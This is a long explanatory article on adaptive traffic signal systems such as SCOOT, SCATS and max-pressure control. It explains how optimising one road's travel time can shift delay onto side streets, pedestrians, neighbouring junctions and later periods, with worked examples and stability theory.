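# Adaptive traffic signals and displaced costs: what the record shows about judging AI control systems on a local metric

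## How adaptive traffic signals work and where their costs can go

Adaptive signal control is software that continually adjusts the timing of traffic lights in response to measured traffic. Engineers began running urban signals from digital computers in the early 1960s, and the two best-known adaptive systems date from the 1970s. Traffic engineers in New South Wales developed SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, in 1974. It now runs in about 150 cities in 27 countries, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began work on SCOOT, the Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique, in 1973. It is now used in over 350 towns and cities, according to TRL Software's product page, *SCOOT*.

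A city often buys adaptive signals to speed up one busy road, then judges them by travel time along that road. Trips there can get faster because the new timing wastes less green, in which case nobody need lose, or because it gives the main road time that other people were using, such as pedestrians and drivers on side streets or two junctions away. Many installations probably do some of both, and a system that slows some people down may still be worthwhile if the gains are larger. Other automated systems that people tune to a single number are hard to judge for the same reason, and traffic engineers have more than forty years of experience with this problem.

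### Cycle, split and offset

A traffic signal gives conflicting movements a green light in turn. The cycle is the time it takes for every movement to get one turn, typically 40 to 120 seconds. The split is each movement's share of the cycle, and the offset is the time shift between the cycles of neighbouring signals. If cars need 20 seconds to drive from one junction to the next, and the second light turns green 20 seconds after the first, then a group of cars, called a platoon, meets a green light at both. This is easy to arrange in one direction, but in two directions, or across a grid of crossing routes, every choice of offsets is a compromise.

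Part of each cycle goes unused because queues take time to start moving and the junction has to clear between greens. This lost time stays roughly the same however long the cycle is, so a longer cycle carries more traffic per hour. It also makes people who arrive on red wait longer.

For a fixed-time plan, an engineer counts the traffic, calculates timings for average conditions and loads them into the controller, often with separate plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours between. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) points out that the counts behind a plan are often months or years old, and that no plan can allow for an accident in advance. Vehicle-actuated signals use sensors to extend the green while vehicles keep arriving, up to a preset maximum, and to end it early when no more come. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes that actuated signals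 can run alone or in coordination with others. Adaptive control goes further by recalculating the cycle, split or offset while traffic is running, usually for a group of junctions together.

Some early attempts at this picked a plan from a library to match the latest counts, and others computed a fresh plan every so often. The UK Department for Transport's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet for road authorities, says that neither worked as well as changing plans on a fixed schedule. Hunt and colleagues explain that switching plans disrupts traffic for two cycles or more, so a new plan must run for at least ten or fifteen minutes to make up for the disruption, and random variation makes traffic hard to predict that far ahead. SCOOT avoids this problem by making thousands of very small changes instead.

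### One adjustment by SCOOT

SCOOT's sensors are usually wire loops in the road surface. Engineers place them as far back from the stop line as they can, ideally just past the previous signal. As vehicles cross a loop, the computer builds a profile of how the flow rises and falls over one signal cycle. It estimates the queue from this profile, the usual driving time from the loop to the stop line, and whether the light is red or green. In this estimate, vehicles that arrive during red join the back of the queue, and vehicles leave from the front during green at a preset rate called the saturation flow.

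A hypothetical junction has a 90-second cycle and a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour in each lane. The main road has 48 seconds of green, the side street has 32, and the remaining 10 seconds are lost time. In the main road's busiest lane, 900 vehicles arrive an hour, and in the side street's, 500. Degree of saturation is arriving traffic divided by the traffic that the green can serve. Green for 48 seconds in every 90 can serve 960 vehicles an hour, so the main road's degree of saturation is 900/960, or 94%. The side street's is 500/640, or 78%.

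A few seconds before the main road's green is due to end, SCOOT compares ending it on schedule with ending it slightly early or late, by 1 to 4 seconds according to the Department for Transport. Ending it 4 seconds late would give the main road 52 seconds of green at 87% saturation and the side street 28 seconds at 89%. Ending it 4 seconds early would push the main road past 100%. SCOOT picks the option that makes the highest saturation at the junction as low as possible, after allowing for queues, congestion and minimum greens. Here it picks the late ending, because the highest saturation would be 89%, compared with 94% on schedule. This leaves the side street nearly full, when it previously had room to spare. SCOOT then makes a smaller, lasting change to its stored timing, so the timing adjusts to a real shift in traffic over several minutes but is little affected by a chance bunch of cars.

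The rule treats both roads the same way, so if the traffic had been reversed, the side street would have gained the 4 seconds. But the part of SCOOT that sets splits treats each junction independently, so its calculation leaves out effects beyond that junction. In a network of 50 junctions, it makes about 6,000 of these decisions an hour and leaves the timing unchanged in roughly two thirds of them.

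SCOOT sets offsets using predictions for a slightly wider area. Once per cycle, it tests whether moving a junction's whole schedule a few seconds earlier or later would reduce the total predicted queues on the streets that link it to neighbouring signals. Each of these small areas overlaps the next. Hunt and colleagues thought that timing each area well would probably bring the whole network close to its best timing, but wrote that this "cannot be established with certainty".

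The cycle changes least often, at intervals of at least two and a half minutes. SCOOT lengthens or shortens it so that the busiest junction in a preset area runs at about 90% saturation. The other junctions in the area use the same cycle, although quieter ones can run at half its length.

### SCATS and newer systems

SCATS instead takes its main measurements at the stop line, where a detector in each lane registers vehicles as they leave. From the count and the gaps between vehicles, the computer estimates how much of the green time drivers used. Suppose they used 38 seconds of a 40-second green on the main road and 18 seconds of a 25-second green on the side street. These ratios, 95% and 72%, are called degrees of saturation. For the next cycle, SCATS shifts a small percentage of the time to the main road to bring the two ratios closer together. It also tends to lengthen the cycle, because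 the busiest lane is above a target that engineers typically set at 90%. It chooses offsets from values that engineers have entered beforehand, according to which links have the heaviest flow. Within these limits, the roadside controller can still end a green early or skip a movement for which nobody is waiting.

SCATS has no model of approaching traffic, so it reacts to the last cycle, while SCOOT partly anticipates the next one. Its stop-line detectors also give little information about how far back a queue reaches. Neither difference clearly makes one system better in practice, and both systems aim for something like balance between the traffic movements they measure.

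*Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) evaluated two systems, InSync and SynchroGreen, on eight roads. Both put more explicit weight on the main road. InSync drops the conventional fixed cycle, guarantees a moving band of green along the main road, and fits other traffic movements into the gaps. Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written timing rule with one that a program learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation, from a numerical reward for results such as shorter queues. Other tools estimate delay from phone location data and suggest timings that engineers enter themselves. Boston and Beijing are among the cities now using some type of newer system.

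### What evaluators measure

FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Gettman, Fok and colleagues, 2013) defines the usual measures. Delay is the extra time a trip takes compared with driving it unimpeded. A stop is a prolonged period below a threshold speed, for instance under 3 miles an hour for more than ten seconds, so creeping forward in a queue does not count as several stops. Queue length is the number of vehicles waiting, or the distance they fill. Corridor travel time is the time it takes to drive from one end of a chosen road to the other.

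Delay can be calculated from queues. If an average of 12 vehicles are waiting over the course of an hour, their drivers lose 12 hours in total. SCOOT uses this relationship in its basic performance index, which is the sum of the average queues in its area. Engineers can also add a weighted count of stops. This target is much broader than corridor travel time, the measure outsiders most often use to judge SCOOT.

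This is largely because travel times along the main road are easier to collect than delays on side streets or to pedestrians. Two Bluetooth readers, one at each end of a road, can match passing devices day and night with nobody on site. Before such readers were available, evaluators sent out test cars, which were not cheap, but a handful of runs still gave a figure for the entire road. The FHWA guide reports that most evaluators settled on a "reasonable" number of runs, perhaps 2 to 15 in each direction. For side streets, somebody has to stand at each approach, or watch a video of it, and count. Somebody also has to time pedestrian delay with a stopwatch. In one Florida evaluation that the guide describes, the side-street survey lasted 30 minutes. Most studies include some side-street data, but it is sparse compared with the travel times, and many give travel times only from end to end, leaving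 out drivers who turn on or off along the way.

Even on the main road, measured travel time depends on where timing starts. The FHWA guide warns that holding a long queue at the first signal can artificially improve travel time on the rest of the route. A test car that starts beyond that queue records a fast trip that leaves out the wait. Bluetooth measurements can have the same error if the readers first detect a car as it leaves the first junction. In the guide's trial, on Power Road, Bluetooth gave significantly shorter times than test cars did.

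### Five places where a cost can go

Adaptive signals can most obviously shift delay to the minor street. When the cycle length is fixed, extra green time for one movement reduces the green time for another. The added delay may be slight if the side street had green time to spare, but severe if it was already close to capacity, because queues grow quickly as saturation nears 100%. Main-road drivers may also be the ones delayed. According to the trade magazine Roads & Bridges, an adaptive system can turn out to favor "access equity", a fair share of green for every movement, over smooth flow on the main road.

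Adaptive signals can also cause delays at neighbouring junctions. Green at one signal releases a platoon of vehicles towards the next, and if the street between them is short, the queue may grow back until it blocks the upstream junction. Engineers call this spillback, and it is the worst of the local failures because a blocked junction also delays people who were not going that way. Hand-tuning carries the same risk. FHWA cautions that adjustments to fix a problem at one junction are usually made without considering the effect on nearby ones. SCOOT can partly prevent spillback because its detector loops lie at the upstream end of the street, where they register a queue that is about to block the junction. It then improves the offsets on short streets, even if this worsens them on longer ones, which have room to store vehicles.

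Engineers sometimes move a queue on purpose. SCOOT's "gating" function holds back traffic on chosen approaches once a critical street reaches a set level of saturation. The Department for Transport reports that gating prevented the one-way system in Kingston town centre from locking up. Drivers on the gated approaches wait longer so that traffic in the centre keeps moving, but they may well be better off if the alternative was gridlock.

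Adaptive signals can also add delay on other routes. When a road becomes faster, some drivers switch to it and some people make trips they would otherwise have skipped. This induced traffic uses up part of the gain and adds load to the junctions that feed the road. The roads those drivers left become quieter, a benefit that a corridor study also misses. Gating can instead send impatient drivers down residential streets.

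Detectors also leave some people uncounted. A wire loop registers a bus with fifty passengers as one vehicle. A push button registers that somebody wants to cross, but not how many people are waiting. Hunt and colleagues accept that a lightly used approach may not be worth a detector at all. Engineers can still protect these people in other ways, such as minimum greens that allow for crossing times and the bus priority that SCOOT has offered since 1996. But somebody has to choose these settings, whereas the software counts cars automatically.

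The length of the cycle especially affects pedestrians. If people arrive at random and can start to cross during *w* seconds of a cycle of *C* seconds, their average wait is (*C* − *w*)²/2*C*. When *w* is 10 seconds, the average wait is 21 seconds in a 60-second cycle and 50 seconds in a 120-second cycle. A system that doubles the cycle to relieve its busiest junction can therefore more than double the wait at every crossing that follows the same cycle. SCOOT's half-length cycles exist partly to prevent this. The dispute over Mercer Street in Seattle involved waits like these.

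Finally, costs can move to a later time. Cars held back at 8:15 still have to get through by 9:00, and a survey that ends at 8:30 will miss them. Over months, induced traffic may build up or detectors may fail. A short study can also understate an adaptive system's advantage over fixed-time plans. The Department for Transport estimates that these plans lose about 3% of their effectiveness a year as traffic patterns change, so an adaptive system that looks barely worthwhile in its first month might look better in its third year. The FHWA guide therefore recommends checking performance over months and years.

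### A worked example

Suppose a city retimes the signals on a busy road. Every hour, 1,800 main-road drivers save 10 seconds each, for a total of 5.0 hours. But 400 side-street drivers lose 25 seconds each, or 2.8 hours in total, and 300 pedestrians lose 30 seconds each, or 2.5 hours. These numbers are invented, with one person counted per car.

| Whose time counts | Time saved per hour | Time lost per hour | Balance |
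|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road drivers | 5.0 hours | 0 | +5.0 hours |
| All drivers | 5.0 hours | 2.8 hours | +2.2 hours |
| All drivers and pedestrians | 5.0 hours | 5.3 hours | −0.3 hours |

The 10 seconds saved on the main road is a local metric, a measure of success that covers only part of what the system affects. It is accurate, and it stays the same in all three rows. The 2.8 hours lost by side-street drivers and the 2.5 hours lost by pedestrians are displaced costs, meaning losses that the system causes outside its local metric. The drivers' loss is a displaced cost even in the second row, where the total is still a clear gain. The rows differ in their evaluation boundary, which is the places, people and period whose gains and losses the evaluation counts.

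The net loss is only about 17 minutes an hour. Two buses an hour on the main road, each carrying fifty people who also save 10 seconds, would cancel it exactly, as would an average of nine people in every eight cars.

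## Theory when drivers keep their routes

The simplest theory of traffic signals takes drivers' routes as fixed. The same cars reach the same junctions whatever the signal timing, so a change in timing can only alter where and how long people wait. This assumption rules out induced traffic, but it lets engineers calculate who gains and who loses.

### Green time is a fixed sum

The 90-second cycle in the SCOOT example had 80 seconds of green to divide, so giving the main road an extra second took one from the side street. *Maximum pressure controller for stabilizing queues in signalized arterial networks* (Kouvelas, Lioris and colleagues, 2014) applies the same limit on total green time to every junction in its model, along with a minimum green for each phase (a set of movements that get green together).

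To estimate how much delay a split causes, engineers often use a formula that F. V. Webster published in 1958, which Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, call the most famous of its kind. It gives the average delay per vehicle in seconds:

*d* = *C*(1 − *λ*)² / (2(1 − *λx*)) + *x*² / (2*q*(1 − *x*)) − 0.65 × ∛(*C*/*q*²) × *x*^(2 + 5*λ*)

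*C* is the cycle length in seconds, *λ* is the green share of the cycle, *q* is the number of vehicles arriving per second, and *x* is the degree of saturation.

The first term is the delay if cars arrived at even intervals. A queue builds during red and drains during green, and the divisor allows for cars that join the back while the front is moving off. The second term is the added delay from irregular arrivals. In some cycles more cars arrive than the green can serve, and the leftover cars wait for the next green. This term is small when traffic is light but grows without limit as *x* approaches 1. The last term is a correction that Webster fitted to simulated traffic, and it usually reduces the total by 5% to 15%.

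The formula can be applied to the hypothetical junction used earlier to explain SCOOT, where the busiest lane carries 900 vehicles an hour on the main road and 500 on the side street. Suppose the 4-second shift towards the main road became permanent.

| Green time | Average delay, main road | Average delay, side street |
|---|---|---|
| Main road 48 seconds, side street 32 | 42 seconds | 32 seconds |
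| Main road 52 seconds, side street 28 | 24 seconds | 49 seconds |

Drivers in the main-road lane save 4.7 hours in total for every hour of traffic, and drivers in the side-street lane lose 2.4. That loss is a displaced cost, but the junction as a whole gains 2.3 hours. A study of the main road alone would correctly report a 44% cut in delay there but would not show how close the side street now is to capacity. Moving another 4 seconds of green time to the main road would push the side street to 104% saturation, and its queue would then grow for as long as the peak lasted.

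These numbers are rough near 100% saturation. The formula describes traffic that has settled into a steady pattern, so it overstates the delay in a peak that ends after an hour.

### Longer cycles and other people's waits

If most movements at a junction are nearly full, engineers can lengthen the cycle. With 10 seconds lost in each cycle, an 80-second cycle leaves 70 seconds of green and a 120-second cycle leaves 110. If the minor street's green rises from 20 seconds to 25 and the major street gets the rest, the major street's green rises from 50 seconds to 85, and each of its lanes can carry 1,275 vehicles an hour, up from 1,125.

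The formula given earlier for pedestrians' waits also applies to a driver who reaches the minor street's signal at a random moment and finds no queue. The mean wait is the red time squared divided by twice the cycle length. It is 22.5 seconds with 60 seconds of red in an 80-second cycle, and 37.6 seconds with 95 seconds of red in a 120-second cycle. The mean wait grows by two thirds even though the minor street gets more green per cycle than before. Most of the increase comes from the longer cycle. If the minor street had kept its quarter of the cycle, with 90 seconds of red, the mean wait would still have been 33.8 seconds.

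This may be a good trade. If 1,100 vehicles an hour use each major-street lane, the change reduces that street's saturation from 98% to 86%. By Webster's formula, this saves its drivers far more time than the 25 minutes an hour that 100 minor-street drivers lose in total. At three in the morning, the same long cycle would help nobody and would still make people wait longer at red lights.

### Spillback

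Webster's formula treats the road beyond the junction as clear. *Identification and Analysis of Queue Spillovers in City Street Networks* (Geroliminis and Skabardonis, 2011) studies what happens when it isn't. The paper describes spillback from one junction to the next, and a smaller version in which turning cars fill their bay and block the lane beside it.

A single green can overfill a short street if the next signal stays red throughout. At about 25 feet per waiting car, a 500-foot street holds 20 cars per lane, and a 48-second green can release 24. The upstream junction would score well on queue length because it cleared its own queue quickly, but the cars would now be waiting one block further on. A longer cycle increases the risk, because longer greens release longer platoons.

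Displaced delay can also return to the junction it came from. Geroliminis and Skabardonis draw three signals in a row. The furthest upstream has spare capacity and clears its queue every cycle. A queue that begins at the furthest downstream signal blocks the middle one, and after two cycles it reaches the upstream one. Extra green there would be useless because the obstruction is two junctions away.

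They tested a way of detecting this on Lincoln Avenue in Los Angeles, a main road with seven signals. If cars cover a detector for longer than the red light lasts, the queue isn't moving off at its normal rate, which suggests something further on is blocking it. They had no cameras to confirm this, so they compared the detector data with the movements of test cars carrying GPS. Test cars at one junction averaged less than 9 miles an hour in the cycles the method flagged, and stopped repeatedly during green.

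### Max-pressure control

A junction can avoid this kind of damage without information about the whole network. Under max-pressure control, each junction uses only the queues on the streets leading into and out of it, yet mathematicians have proved that the rule has a valuable property across an entire network. The rule comes from research on radio networks, where each node decides which data packets to forward. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) credits two independent efforts with applying it to traffic signals, one by Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn and colleagues in 2012 and the other by Pravin Varaiya in 2013.

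In Varaiya's version, the controller repeats three steps at regular intervals:

1. For each movement, it takes the number of vehicles waiting and subtracts the number waiting on the street they are heading for. If that street has several queues, it uses their average, weighted by the share of vehicles that will join each one.
2. It multiplies each result by the movement's saturation flow and adds up the products for all movements in a phase. The sum is the phase's pressure.
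3. It gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

If all saturation flows are equal, they can be left out of the comparison. Suppose 20 cars are waiting on the main road and 18 on the street beyond it, so the pressure is 2. On the side street, 8 cars are waiting to enter an empty road, so the pressure is 8. The side street gets the green although its queue is less than half as long. If 6 of its cars get through before the next decision, 2 are left on the side street and 6 are waiting on the road beyond it, so the pressure falls to −4. The main road's pressure is still 2 if nothing else has changed, so it gets the next green. A rule that always served the longest queue would have given the main road the first green, sending more cars towards the 18 already waiting.

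### The stability theorem

The theorem concerns demand that the network could serve, which Varaiya calls feasible. Demand is feasible if some set of average green shares would give every movement more capacity than its average arrivals. In the simplest case, from Levin's *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (2023), two conflicting movements can each discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour, and no signal can serve them if their combined arrivals exceed 1,800.

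Max-pressure control is stable for every feasible demand, meaning that the long-run average number of vehicles in the network stays below some finite limit. No controller can achieve this once demand exceeds the network's capacity.

The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths across the network. Moving one car from a queue of 20 to a queue of 18 lowers this sum by 2 (from 400 + 324 to 361 + 361), while moving one from a queue of 8 to an empty road lowers it by 14 (from 64 to 49 + 1). The phase with the highest pressure is therefore roughly the one that shrinks the sum fastest. Varaiya showed that, for feasible demand, the expected change in the sum at each step is at most *k* − *εX*, where *X* is the total number of vehicles and *k* and *ε* are positive constants. When queues are long, this bound is negative, so the sum tends to fall. The bound also implies that the long-run average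 of *X* can't exceed *k*/*ε*.

Each junction uses only local information, but the max-pressure rule reduces a quantity that covers every queue in the network. It is therefore an exception to the idea that local control must shift its problems to neighboring junctions. Not all local control has this property. Kouvelas and colleagues cite a proof that fully actuated control, which is also local, does not stabilize queues in this way. Levin points out that a fixed-time plan with the right green shares could carry just as much traffic as max-pressure control, but somebody would need to know the demand to calculate those shares, whereas max-pressure control needs no demand forecast.

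The original proof makes some strong assumptions:

- Cars join the next queue as soon as they leave the last one.
- Queues take up no road space, so the next street always has room.
- Every turning movement has its own queue, with no shared lanes.
- Arrivals vary at random around a constant average.
- The share of drivers making each turn is known and does not respond to the signals.

Most of the early proofs also leave out the time lost in switching phases. The theorem assumes fixed turning shares, so it applies only when drivers keep their routes. Smith and colleagues found a one-junction network where modified forms of max-pressure control fail once drivers can change routes, though Smith's own P0 rule does not fail there.

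### What stability leaves out

The theorem keeps the average queue finite but allows it to be very long, because the limit *k*/*ε* grows as demand approaches capacity and *ε* shrinks. The rule also does not minimize delay. Al Asif and colleagues describe a simulation of 33 junctions in which max-pressure control cut total travel time by 8.2% when installed at every junction, but by 11.35% when installed at only 20 well-chosen ones.

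A stable network can also have very unequal waits. A single car waiting to enter an empty road has a pressure of 1. If the main road's pressure never drops below 2, that car never gets a green light, yet the average queue stays small and the theorem still holds. Levin warns that such drivers may decide the signal is broken and run the red light.

Limited road space is a more serious problem. Suppose the street beyond the main road is full with 18 cars. The main road's pressure is still 2, so if one car is waiting on the side street, the original rule gives the green to the main road, where nobody can move, and holds the side-street car at a red even though it could have gone.

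### Later versions

Kouvelas and colleagues account for limited space by dividing each queue by the number of vehicles its street can hold. If the main road in this example has room for 40 cars, its pressure becomes 20/40 − 18/18, or −0.5. If the side street has room for 20, its single car gives it a pressure of 1/20, or 0.05, and it gets the green. But each car on a small street now counts for more, so small streets can get too much green when traffic is light. Jean Gregoire and colleagues replaced the fraction with a curve that treats all streets alike when they are nearly empty and rises more steeply as they fill. They didn't prove that their version is stable.

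In 2019, Li and Jabari proved stability with limited queue space for a version that gives extra weight to cars close to the junction, but their proof still needs unlimited queues on the roads leading into the network. Levin explains why such proofs usually need this. If every street had a maximum queue, the average queue would be finite under any controller, so every controller would count as stable. Modellers therefore put the cars that the network can't take at its edge. In a real city the edge is another street, and an evaluation limited to the controlled area would leave out the queue there.

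Some designs hold traffic there deliberately, much as SCOOT's gating does. A network that is too full serves fewer trips, so *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) combines max-pressure control with limits on the traffic entering congested areas. Cui and colleagues proved in 2026 that a related scheme guarantees a minimum throughput and keeps average queues inside the network below a set bound.

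The usual remedy for long waits is to bring back the signal cycle. *Decentralized Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* (2013) presents a version of the original rule that keeps the stability proof while dividing a fixed cycle among all the phases. Each phase's share is proportional to *e*^(*θP*), where *P* is its pressure and *θ* is a setting that engineers choose. With *θ* at 0.1, two phases with pressures of 2 and 8 get 35% and 65% of the green, whereas the original rule would give all of it to the phase with the higher pressure. A design that Levin and colleagues published in 2020 serves every phase at least once per cycle and caps the cycle's length. This reduces the range of demand the network can handle, because some green has to go to phases that hardly need it.

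The same trade-off arises with pedestrians. In 2024 Xu and colleagues added a rule that forces a crossing to open once it has been closed for a set time. In simulation, shorter limits cut pedestrian delay substantially but increased vehicle delay and reduced how much traffic the network could carry. Liu and colleagues instead included waiting pedestrians in the pressure calculation, scaled down so that they wouldn't dominate it. In their simulations, this produced less total delay per person than either the forced crossings or the original rule. That makes it the better design if everyone's time counts equally, but it doesn't limit how long a pedestrian can wait.

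Levin wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to add green waves without losing the guarantee. Researchers have since found at least two ways. One gives a movement extra pressure when the signal upstream has just released a platoon towards it. This provably keeps the full stable range, but in simulation stronger coordination generally made conflicting directions worse, so side streets can evidently get slower even when the guarantee holds. The other, from Ahmed, Liu and Gayah in 2025, adjusts the pressure for the speed of approaching and departing cars, and they also proved that it doesn't shrink the range of feasible demand.

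Tan and colleagues proved in 2026 that max-pressure control can remain stable when only some cars report their positions, provided that reports arrive regularly enough. The guarantee can fail if a congested movement has no reporting cars for a long time. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, Zhu and Tan (2026) let a learning program adjust how the controller combines several measures of pressure, and they proved stability for streets with finite space. Their controller still picks phases by maximum pressure. Many other learned controllers use pressure only as a reward during training, and Al Asif and colleagues caution that the stability guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to them.

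### Tests on real roads

Field tests are few and small. At one junction in Jerusalem, Mercader and colleagues tested a version based on travel times and reported about 4% less travel time than under the earlier fixed-time plan. Their baseline came from historical data, and their Bluetooth readers missed any vehicle without a detectable device. Dixit and colleagues tested a related method at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, using delay estimates from phone data. On the approach that improved most at each junction, delay fell by 12% to 30%, and Levin notes that total delay fell at all seven. But Dixit and colleagues' method leaves out the downstream queue, the part of the rule that is supposed to protect neighbouring junctions.

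The most recent test that Al Asif and colleagues describe, published by Zoabi and Haddad in 2025, took place at a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, where queues were shorter than under the existing actuated signals. The controller kept the junction's phase order, minimum green times and coordination with other signals, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary practice. All three tests suggest that pressure-like rules can work well at individual junctions. But none ran the original queue-counting rule across a network, so the support for the theorem's main claim still comes from mathematics and simulation.

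## Theory when drivers change their routes

The max-pressure theorem assumes that drivers keep making the same turns whatever the signals do, but over a few weeks they probably won't. Drivers who find a faster road start using it, and an adaptive system then responds to the traffic they bring. A new timing can therefore look good in its first week and slow everyone down by its third month, or start badly and improve.

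### User equilibrium

Suppose thousands of people drive from a suburb to a town centre by either of two routes. If the first route is faster, some drivers switch to it, which slows it down and speeds up the second. Drivers keep switching until both routes take the same time. Traffic modellers call this user equilibrium, meaning that no driver can save time by switching if no one else changes route. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, give the general rule that all the routes people use between two places take the same time, and no unused route is quicker. The basic model assumes that drivers know every travel time perfectly.

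Traffic in user equilibrium can be inefficient. Each driver considers only their own travel time, so a different set of routes might get everyone to their destinations sooner, but no driver can bring it about by switching alone.

With fixed signals, the standard model has a single equilibrium because extra traffic always slows a road down. With adaptive signals, extra traffic can make a road faster, which gives other drivers a reason to switch to it. In a simulation from *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025), one signal divides 40 seconds of green between two routes. Once traffic on one route reaches a threshold, the signal raises that route's green from 19 seconds to 31 and cuts the other's from 21 seconds to 9.

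### The loop between signals and drivers

Engineers usually retime signals for the traffic they have counted. In *Route choice and traffic signal control*, Liu and Smith (2015) credit Allsop in 1974 and Gartner in 1976 with first pointing out that the timing should also allow for how drivers will react.

A natural approach is to retime the signals, wait for drivers to settle into new routes, retime for the new traffic, and repeat until nothing changes. Smith and van Vuren (1993), in *Traffic Equilibrium with Responsive Traffic Control*, treat this alternation both as a way to calculate an equilibrium and as a highly idealised description of how an adaptive system operates. In the idealised version, the signals stay fixed on day 1 while drivers settle into routes. On day 2 the drivers keep those routes while the signals adjust, and on day 3 the drivers change routes again.

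Dickson (1981), in *A note on traffic assignment and signal timings*, showed with a simple example that alternately retiming signals and letting drivers change routes can raise total travel time. Each retiming cuts delay for the traffic now on the road, and each driver who then switches saves time. But retiming doesn't account for where drivers will go next, and drivers don't account for the delay they cause each other. The example doesn't show how often total travel time rises as a result.

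### Two routes and one signal

An invented example, much simpler than any real junction, shows how the loop can go wrong. A narrow street through a town and a wide bypass meet at one signal. The street is shorter and has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour. The bypass has a saturation flow of 3,600 but takes 60 seconds longer to drive. Every hour, 2,200 drivers make the trip.

No time is lost between greens, so the two green shares, *g*₁ for the short route and *g*₂ for the long one, add up to 1. The average delay at the signal is 20*X*/(1 − *X*) seconds, where *X* is the degree of saturation. Like the delay in Webster's formula, it grows without limit as *X* approaches 1.

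Suppose the signal equalises *X* on the two routes, which is roughly how SCOOT and SCATS divide green time. If *n* drivers take the short route, then:

*X* = *n* / (1,800*g*₁) = (2,200 − *n*) / (3,600*g*₂)

Because the green shares add up to 1, this gives:

*X* = *n*/1,800 + (2,200 − *n*)/3,600 = (*n* + 2,200)/3,600

Equal saturation means equal delay at the signal, so the short route is always 60 seconds faster overall, and drivers keep moving to it. *X* rises for everybody as they move, and reaches 1 when 1,400 drivers are on the short route. Past that point, no split of the green can serve all 2,200. A minimum green for the bypass would limit the damage but wouldn't prevent it. If the bypass always got 10% of the green and the street got the rest, the junction could still serve only 1,980 drivers an hour.

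van Vuren (1990), in *The influence of cost assumptions*, studied a very similar pair of roads, with saturation flows of 2,000 and 4,000 and a bypass that took only 10.8 seconds longer. Using Webster's delay formula, he found that equal saturation could push all the traffic onto the narrow road, where the junction could serve only half of what it was capable of. A rule that minimised delay for the current traffic could fail in the same way. From a favourable starting split, though, both rules ended up close to the best possible travel time.

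### Smith's P0 rule

Mike Smith proposed a different rule, called P0, in 1979. For each approach, it multiplies the saturation flow by the average delay. It then moves green time towards the approach with the higher product until the two are equal. In the example, this requires:

1,800*d*₁ = 3,600*d*₂, so *d*₁ = 2*d*₂

Here *d*₁ is the delay at the signal on the short route and *d*₂ is the delay on the long one. User equilibrium requires the whole trip to take the same time on both routes, so:

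*d*₁ = *d*₂ + 60

Together these give delays of 120 seconds on the short route and 60 on the long one. Putting those delays into the formula 20*X*/(1 − *X*) gives saturations of 6/7 and 3/4. The green shares then have to add up to 1:

*n* / (1,800 × 6/7) + (2,200 − *n*) / (3,600 × 3/4) = 1

The solution is *n* ≈ 667 drivers on the short route and 1,533 on the long one. The short route gets 43% of the green time, and the junction serves all 2,200 drivers.

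The table compares the two rules, with the signals fully adjusted to the traffic in each row. Times are in seconds and include the bypass's extra 60 seconds of driving.

| Drivers on the short route | Equal saturation: short route | Equal saturation: long route | P0: short route | P0: long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 52 | 112 | 88 | 104 |
| 667 | 78 | 138 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 220 | 220 | 170 |
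| 1,300 | 700 | 760 | 880 | 500 |

Under P0, drivers join the short route when fewer than 667 people use it and leave when more do, so the number using it returns to 667 after a disturbance. Under equal saturation, the short route is faster in every row.

Suppose a city running P0 switches to equal saturation. At first, 667 drivers are on the short route, and their delay at the signal falls from 120 seconds to 78, a cut of 35%. Delay for the 1,533 drivers on the bypass rises from 60 seconds to 78. The junction's total delay stays at 47.8 hours for every hour of traffic, so the bypass drivers lose as much time as the others gain. A study of the short route in the first week would report a clear success. But drivers then start moving to the short route, and by the time it has 1,000 of them, their delay is 160 seconds, which leaves the drivers who gained at first worse off than they were under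 P0.

P0 doesn't minimise travel time either. If the city closed the short street to this traffic and gave the bypass all the green, the delay at the signal would be 31 seconds. Everyone's trip would then take 91 seconds on the table's scale, compared with 120 under P0. P0 keeps the junction able to serve the demand, but it can make trips slower than necessary.

### Why delay is multiplied by saturation flow

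Equal saturation gives the most green time to the approaches that are already busiest. Smith and colleagues explain that P0 is instead meant to keep delay low on approaches with high saturation flow, even if few drivers use them yet, so that traffic moves to roads with room for it.

Their proof treats red time as extra traffic. An approach with saturation flow *s* that is red for a share *r* of the time loses capacity of *sr* vehicles an hour. They add this to the real flow *x* and assume that the delay at the signal is a function of the sum alone, *f*(*x* + *sr*), which rises steeply as the sum approaches *s*. They then measure the area under each approach's delay curve and each road's driving-time curve, and add up these areas across the network.

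An extra vehicle on an approach raises this total at a rate equal to the travel time there. Extra red time raises it at a rate of *s* × *f*, the product of saturation flow and delay that P0 uses. If the steps are small enough, the total therefore falls when drivers move to quicker routes and when P0 moves red time to the approach with the lower product. If the delay curves are also steep enough, the total grows without limit as any approach nears capacity. Traffic that starts within capacity therefore stays there, because the total does not rise.

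The total serves the same purpose as the sum of squared queues in Varaiya's proof, but it also accounts for drivers' route choices. Smith and colleagues proved that, when drivers change routes and signals change timings as their model specifies, travel times stay bounded and the system approaches a set of equilibria for any steady demand the network can serve. Only part of Webster's formula has the required form, and they left a proof for the full formula to later work.

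Max-pressure control can fail when drivers change their routes, because it responds to queues and drivers' choices affect where queues form. Smith and colleagues showed this with a junction that has four routes. The shortest can discharge 2 vehicles a second, and the other three, which get green together, can discharge 1 each. The signal must give the shortest route at least 3/7 of the green, so the junction can serve at most 18/7, or about 2.57, vehicles a second.

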